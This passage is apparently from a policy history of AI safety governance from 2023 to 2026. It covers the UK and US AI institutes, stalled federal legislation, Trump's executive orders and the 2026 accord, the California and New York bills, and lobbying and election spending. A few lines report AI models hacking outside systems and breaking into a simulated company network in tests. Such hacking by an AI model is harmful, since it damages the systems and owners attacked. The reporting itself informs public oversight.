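The critics were largely right about the guest list and the agenda. A summit on "frontier AI" was bound to spend less time on benefit fraud algorithms than on biological weapons, and the term came from researchers at GovAI and elsewhere. But "regulation" is too strong a word for the work the network dominated, because the institute could test a model only with the company's permission and couldn't forbid anything.

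The research centres' influence is harder to judge. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and all three signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI that month. He also wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit, and either of these could explain why he held a summit. The taskforce already existed, with its £100 million, before Hogarth arrived. The research centres probably mattered most between April and September, when the taskforce, set up partly to promote British AI, became a body that tested for catastrophic risks. Ministers could make that change quickly because they could find people who already knew roughly what to test for. Cabinet papers from that summer might show whether anyone inside government had asked for the change before the outsiders did.

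### What lasted

The two governments announced their institutes within a week of each other, and the institutes had much in common.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 November 2023 | 26 October 2023 (launched on 2 November) |
| Early funding | $10 million for 2024 | £100 million, promised to the taskforce |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
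| New name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
| Role in late 2026 | Voluntary reviews of new models | Testing and research on frontier models |

In December 2024 Buchanan told CSIS that he expected "far more continuity than not continuity" under Trump. He knew the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order, but he thought the order's main ideas were not very partisan. Trump revoked it 42 days later, on his first day back in office. AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for the reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

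In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted against them, researchers at RAND warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

A law would probably have protected the reporting duty, but the lack of one can't explain why the British institute did better than the American one, because neither institute had an act of its own. The British institute also went through a change of governing party, in July 2024, and Labour kept it. It had far more money and did not depend on an executive order that the opposition had promised to revoke. Ministers also moved it towards subjects that any government cares about, saying when they renamed it in 2025 that it would concentrate on security threats such as cyberattacks and would not work on bias or free speech. This remit was narrower than the one critics had complained about in 2023.

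In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from a test that few other public bodies could have built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

The American institute survived too, with a new name and a remit that stressed standards and national security more than safety. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The work that depended on companies' cooperation outlasted the compulsory part of the 2023 policy.

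### Why Congress passed no law

Congress had plenty of advice on AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on it in late 2023, and Horizon fellows worked for his three closest colleagues on the subject. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced models. In December 2024, a bipartisan House group produced a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the House Science Committee (2026). By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law requiring developers to test their most powerful models or report on them.

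Experts plausibly helped to persuade Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, to propose AI oversight, but he never had the votes to pass it. After hearing Alstott and others in September 2023, Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following April, he and three colleagues from both parties sent Senate leaders a proposal for overseeing the most dangerous models. Their letter, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), built on the order's reporting rules. They introduced a bill in December 2024, but it died with that Congress a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

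One reason was that members who agreed about the danger disagreed about the remedy. Experts were split over licences, for example, so adding advisers did not settle whether licensing would help or harm. Members could also support the report without choosing among its ideas, because it made 89 recommendations, many of them for things like school education and computing power for researchers.

The order probably also made a law harder to pass. While it was in force, supporters of a law had less reason to hurry. Once Trump had promised to repeal it, a Republican who voted to put its contents into law would have been siding with Biden. Divided government made agreement difficult in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't explain why no law passed in the next two years, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers. By then the companies and investors who opposed regulation were spending heavily,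 and much of the debate in Congress had shifted to whether federal law should override state laws.

Opponents also had a serious argument. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the federal personnel agency and helps lead Trump's AI task force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules around it. The 10^26 threshold partly supports this view, because researchers soon warned that the computing power used in training was a poor guide to what a model could do. But the order had required the Commerce Department to update its threshold regularly, and Congress could require the same of an agency by law. Kupor's point supports leaving numbers out of a statute much more than it supports having no statute.

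### From the revoked order to the 2026 accord

Trump's officials first rejected Biden's approach, then returned to parts of it. In May 2026 the renamed institute signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers that let it examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. That month Fortune (2026) described the administration as close to adopting many Biden-era policies. One immediate cause of the shift was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House.

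Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives watching, but he cancelled at the last minute. According to Tech Policy Press, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had each spoken to him in the hours before. Someone familiar with the calls dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, though Tech Policy Press found the leaked text milder than he had made it sound.

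Trump signed a version of the executive order without ceremony on 2 June. It invited companies to submit models for government review but did not require it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the administration had briefly considered licences for the most powerful models, which Biden's order had not required either.

Pressure increased over the summer after a series of security failures in which AI models hacked outside systems. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the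 accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it mentions possible future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

Trump then set up a task force to turn this into policy within 120 days. On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Kupor and other officials believe that securities law will give audits and reports to boards force, presumably because a company that misleads its investors about them could be sued. That is plausible for companies with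 public shareholders, but securities law protects investors, and the people harmed by an AI accident may not own shares.

The accord asks for more than Biden's 2023 order, which relied on companies' reports of their own tests, because it wants outsiders to check them. But a company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law later, whereas ignoring the order would have been illegal.

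### Did the earlier experts shape it?

The people who made the 2026 policy mostly came from outside the institutions that Open Philanthropy funded. Curi credits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with pushing for some oversight. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director led much of the drafting of the June order. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as the task force's heads. None of these officials built a career in the funded institutions, though their junior staff may include people who did.

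The ideas are more familiar, since outside audits were among the most popular proposals in the 2023 survey of experts on company practices. But audits are also routine in banking and accounting, and a former investor such as Kupor probably did not need an AI researcher to suggest them, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of influence.

The strongest evidence of earlier influence is the testing centre in the Commerce Department. When Mythos alarmed the White House, officials could send models there and use a form of agreement that two companies had first signed in 2024. By October 2026 the centre had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said the Biden administration had also hired probably more than 1,000 people in 2023 and 2024 to build AI expertise across agencies. Nobody seems to have published how many stayed.

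However, a connection with the safety movement had become a disadvantage with some of the people Trump listened to, although years of work on AI risk had helped Buchanan get his job in 2023. In May 2026, opponents of a voluntary scheme used the word "doomers" against it, and the officials who rescued the scheme could argue for it more easily because nobody thought they belonged to the movement.

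## The turn to lobbying and elections after 2023

By 2026, people worried about advanced AI were lobbying openly for laws and spending millions on congressional elections. Opponents of regulation in Washington were using "doomers" as an insult, and the companies and investors on their side spent more. Most of the older funders' money still went to research and training, and some advocates complained that this left too few people to argue for the policies researchers had proposed.

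### What changed in 2023

ChatGPT got voters and politicians talking about AI, and two public letters made it easier to discuss the worst dangers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so a senator could raise the subject by quoting the industry's leaders.

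Many researchers also began to expect powerful AI sooner. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the group's 2023 survey, the date was 2047. The case for years of research before choosing a policy gets weaker as the decisions come closer. Funders also had less reason to say that nobody knew what to ask for, since Muehlhauser had published 12 tentative policy ideas in April 2023.

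Opponents of regulation organised too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, fought a California safety bill in 2024. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

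### The new groups

Most of the groups that lobby for AI safety laws are 501(c)(4)s, because the law limits how much charities can lobby. Their known backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

| Group | Legal form | Known backers | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | 501(c)(4), closed in 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Meetings with congressional staff, model bills |
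| CAIS Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lobbying on chip security and other national security issues |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Good Ventures, among others | Lobbying in Washington, backed by its own policy research |
| Encode | 501(c)(4) | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grassroots campaigns, state and federal bills |
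| Public First Action | 501(c)(4), tied to three super PACs | Anthropic | Advocacy and, through the super PACs, election spending |

The groups differ in how openly they talk about catastrophe. CAIP asked Congress for a licensing system for the most advanced models, with independent audits and emergency powers, and said plainly that the aim was to reduce the risk of human extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a larger staff and also works on harms AI is already causing. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, so he knows how the offices he lobbies work.

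ControlAI, a non-profit founded in London, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It briefs legislators one at a time, asks them to sign a public statement, and gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

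Public First Action is the richest of the new groups. Carson, one of its leaders, said it had more than $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. The law doesn't require it to name the others.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition has limited effect, because a group that can pay for its lobbying with one donor's money has more of its other donors' money left for elections. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page from Molly White's tracker of political spending by technology companies, also lists about $3.15 million in direct contributions from six Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. It notes a criticism that Anthropic is promoting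 policies that would benefit its own business. The state laws that safety groups have supported bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but a well-funded company that already publishes safety plans would find them easier to obey than a newcomer would.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the CAIS Action Fund and Encode. In California, the term "sponsors" covers outside groups that help develop a bill and lobby for it. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. They would also have needed to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, would have had to hire outside auditors.

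OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would drive developers out of the state and discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to modify, and that regulation should be left to the federal government. Supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. In August Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

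The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

This objection probably wasn't the main reason for the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but it drops the vetoed bill's general duty to prevent disasters and its compulsory audits. This pattern is consistent with industry lobbying, since the companies objected most to the provisions that were dropped. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Newsom would have been cautious without any lobbying because his state depends on the industry's taxes.

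Newsom had also asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise him after the veto. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on these ideas. Advocates had forced the governor to take a position, and experts then supplied a version he could sign. Either group alone would probably have taken longer to produce the law.

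### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works mainly on state bills, worked closely with both and also sponsored SB 53. The RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025 but did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until that December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

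Like SB 1047, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed went beyond reporting requirements and would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of great harm. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back (Ha 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She wanted to replace the text with the exact wording of California's weaker law, but legislators won back some measures that went further than California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December in return for a promise to amend it the next year.

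| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

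The figures for the New York fines come from Briefly's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*, which adds that the amended law cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Even a $3 million fine is trivial for these companies, at less than 0.6% of annual revenue.

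The advocates got more in New York than in California. Companies must report incidents within three days, compared with 15 in California, and must register with a new state office and pay it a fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). A permanent office with its own income can hire specialists, so the law builds some expertise inside the state government. The public will learn less than the officials do because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny.

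Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also had to consider the federal response. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a few days earlier, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act in court. A law that closely resembled California's was easier to defend. Lobbying could explain the weaker text, since it came before Hochul's proposal, but her concern about specificity and the federal threat are serious alternative explanations.

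The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November 2026, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Congress has not acted, but three states have, all after the safety groups began to lobby.

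### What each side spends on lobbying

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. OpenAI had reported $260,000 for 2023. Meta's total also covers taxes, privacy, child safety and other issues, so it greatly overstates what the company spent on AI rules. It is misleading to describe the combined total as spending by "the industry", because Anthropic lobbied for some of the measures that the others opposed.

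The safety groups' spending is harder to add up, because donors don't have to publish gifts to 501(c)(4)s. In 2025, a former CAIP employee roughly estimated that about $800 million a year was going to AI safety of all kinds, and that perhaps 2.5% of that, or $20 million, paid for direct advocacy. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range for the share alone of 1% to 15%, or $8 million to $120 million. It also includes salaries, events and drafting that would not count as lobbying in a company's federal report. By the central estimate, all the safety groups together spent less on advocacy than Meta spent on federal lobbying.

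These sums are small compared with the money for elections. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million, about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is far more than the amount spent on Carrick Flynn's campaign in 2022.

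Leading the Future was the larger network. Its organisers told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Federal records show less because they exclude the non-profits. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the super PACs' income at $80.8 million, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The super PACs spent $37.3 million across 50 races. Half went to support Republicans, 28% to support Democrats and 22% to oppose one Democrat, Alex Bores.

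Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th District and came second in the Democratic primary that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf according to Sataua, or $13.2 million according to Citation Needed. Even the lower figure was more than half of the $23.3 million that the Public First network had spent on all its races by late October.

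The effect of the $8.1 million is hard to judge. Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, and the two AI networks supplied only about half of that. Bores's defeat may still discourage other state legislators from writing bills like his, which was probably part of the purpose. But Public First outspent its rival by at least $5 million, which suggests that legislators who write such bills would also get help.

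These were the AI super PACs' main expenditures in the closest contests. The amounts come from Sataua, except for the lower figure for Bores, which comes from Citation Needed.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | $13.2 million to $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
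| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Both networks could still claim high win rates, though a group can achieve one by giving to favourites. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported in the summer that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, with two still to vote. Every candidate Public First had supported, apart from Bores, had won. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

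By the autumn Leading the Future was avoiding close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Public anger about data centres made the industry's support a liability. Annie Andrews, who ran against Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline", and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

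Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to the backlash. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. It can't take much credit for them, because voters were mostly angry about electricity bills, water and jobs. Most Republicans backed by either network, including some backed by Public First, lost close races. The new members may be more willing to regulate AI companies, but a member who won by opposing a data centre has no particular reason to care whether developers test their models for dangerous abilities.

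### Green-Lowe's count

The people who wanted more lobbying thought the older funders were holding it back. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, tried to measure the imbalance between research and advocacy. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers working on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He went through the websites of every relevant organisation he knew of, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. A "policy analyst" or "fellow" counted as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He classified managers and support staff by what their organisations did. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, people who worked only on recruitment or fundraising, and anyone who seemed to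 oppose all regulation of AI.

The total includes a fraction of a person, which is more precise than the method allows. Green-Lowe admitted that he made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He didn't publish the list, partly because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risks, so outsiders can't check it unless he shares it. He also had a personal stake, because most of the main funders had turned CAIP down and he expected nearly all his staff to lose their jobs.

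Some of his choices lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates, and others raised it. He excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and CAIP's own 10 people. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers gives 4.0 to 1, while counting CAIP's as advocates gives 3.1 to 1. Adding 64 researchers at three British organisations, including GovAI, would raise the original ratio to 4.8 to 1. Researchers still outnumber advocates after each of these changes, although classifying job titles differently could change the ratio further.

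### Are there too many researchers?

Green-Lowe argued that support staff add little when the core team is small. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two would finish more houses if the surveyor helped build. In his view, the core work is getting governments to change the incentives of AI companies. Advocates do this directly by persuading legislators. People who draft bills help the advocates, people who comment on drafts help the drafters, and people who write about AI governance in general help the commentators. Because there were fewer than 60 advocates at the end of this chain, he thought most general papers would change nothing.

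A simple formula shows how strong the argument is. Suppose one advocate working alone does 1 unit of good a year, and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With *A* advocates and *R* researchers, the total is:

*A* × (1 + 0.01*R*)

Green-Lowe's figures give 55.75 × 3.025 = 169 units. If the same 258 people split equally between the two jobs, the total rises to 296. The best split is about 179 advocates and 79 researchers, for a total of 321. The 1% is invented, but whatever percentage one chooses, the best split under this formula never has more researchers than advocates.

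The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that researchers have no effect except through advocates. CSET's researchers brief officials themselves, and some later helped write the chip controls. Green-Lowe anticipated part of this objection. He supposed that every researcher spends 10% of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional, which still leaves almost three researchers per advocate. But he didn't allow for researchers who later become officials.

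The existing mix is best if each researcher also does about 2.5 units of good a year directly, or two and a half times what an advocate achieves alone. This seems plausible for the few people who moved from CSET to the White House, but very unlikely for the average author of a paper that no official reads. The formula therefore supports moving many researchers into advocacy, but not those most likely to enter government.

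Green-Lowe also had direct evidence that advocates could be useful. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI developers. Advocates could tell them this without doing new research. He also listed 11 policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress. In 2021 weeatquince had complained that few people were working out policies, while Green-Lowe complained that the field had since produced ideas and left them unused.

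### Could advocacy backfire?

The main objection to shifting money into lobbying was still sign uncertainty, the concern that a policy might do more harm than good. Green-Lowe thought this objection was out of date. He accepted that it had made sense to start with research, but argued that some measures were now clearly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a very expensive model. He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost the industry $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. A 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, valued at $1 million each, would be worth $1 trillion.

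The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. The 0.1% is a guess, and the benefit would disappear if a badly designed law were equally likely to cause the same disaster, for example by handing the lead to a less careful country. His better point was that anyone who still objected in 2025 should name a specific harm from a specific bill, because general doubts about regulation are no longer enough when there is a text to criticise.

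Another fear was that advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue. The former CAIP employee took this seriously, because Congress rarely repeals a law and a party that has taken a side rarely changes it. CAIP tried to reduce the danger by working with both parties, and Public First ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans for the same reason. But the employee also argued that AI would become a political issue with or without safety advocates. The 2026 elections confirmed this, since the advocates didn't start the fight over data centres. Still, the movement's visibility has harmed it, as the use of "doomers" as an insult shows.

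### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years its staff had held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, and in one case the edits gave a safety office more power. When asked whether this work had reduced the danger from AI, a former employee said that nobody really knew.

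CAIP was partly to blame. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders told the former employee that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The employee then gave the failings more weight, but still thought that funders demanded more of advocates than of researchers.

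The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP several times. Open Philanthropy never did and gave no detailed public explanation. Muehlhauser had written in late 2024 that most outside guesses about why Open Philanthropy rejected applicants were wrong. He said it had limited staff, money and knowledge, and that another funder was often better placed to support a good project.

Green-Lowe suspected that funders were biased toward research because most of them were researchers themselves. He looked up the careers of grantmakers at five major AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, and counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with experience of political advocacy, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. This was close to his ratio for the field as a whole. The ratios could match because researchers prefer to fund researchers, or because most applicants for grantmaking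 jobs come from a field made up mostly of researchers. But the count supports the narrower claim that funders had few people who could tell a good lobbyist from a bad one. That shortage is a reason for caution about funding lobbying in any one year, but hardly a reason to go without such people from 2023 to 2025. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP, and Longview Philanthropy, another of the five, advertised for an AI policy expert that June.

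### How far the funders have moved

Open Philanthropy's views changed more than its grantmaking. In 2020 Muehlhauser could name very few goals that would clearly help. By late 2024 he thought that AI companies needed substantial regulation and that people should criticise them more often for recklessness. His team had directed money to groups that lobbied for rules nearly all the leading companies opposed. Good Ventures had made a large gift to Americans for Responsible Innovation on its recommendation. The former CAIP employee could find no other publicly listed grant to a lobbying group of this kind. But most of the funding for AI still went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. Muehlhauser said this was because he was still unsure which risks were worst and what would reduce them.

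Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. Muehlhauser's team therefore sent such projects to other donors, and he said that good projects were scarcer than money. This gap was awkward for anyone who wanted a federal law, because Republicans were about to control Congress and the White House.

Much of the new political money came from Anthropic and its employees. It gave the safety groups an election budget that older funders had never offered, but it also tied their best-funded organisation to a company with its own interests in how AI is regulated.

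Capacity-building continued alongside the lobbying, and Horizon and GovAI were both still growing in 2026. The former CAIP employee counted more than 10 programmes in 2025 that trained people for AI safety research and none that trained them for advocacy, although Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider an application to start one.
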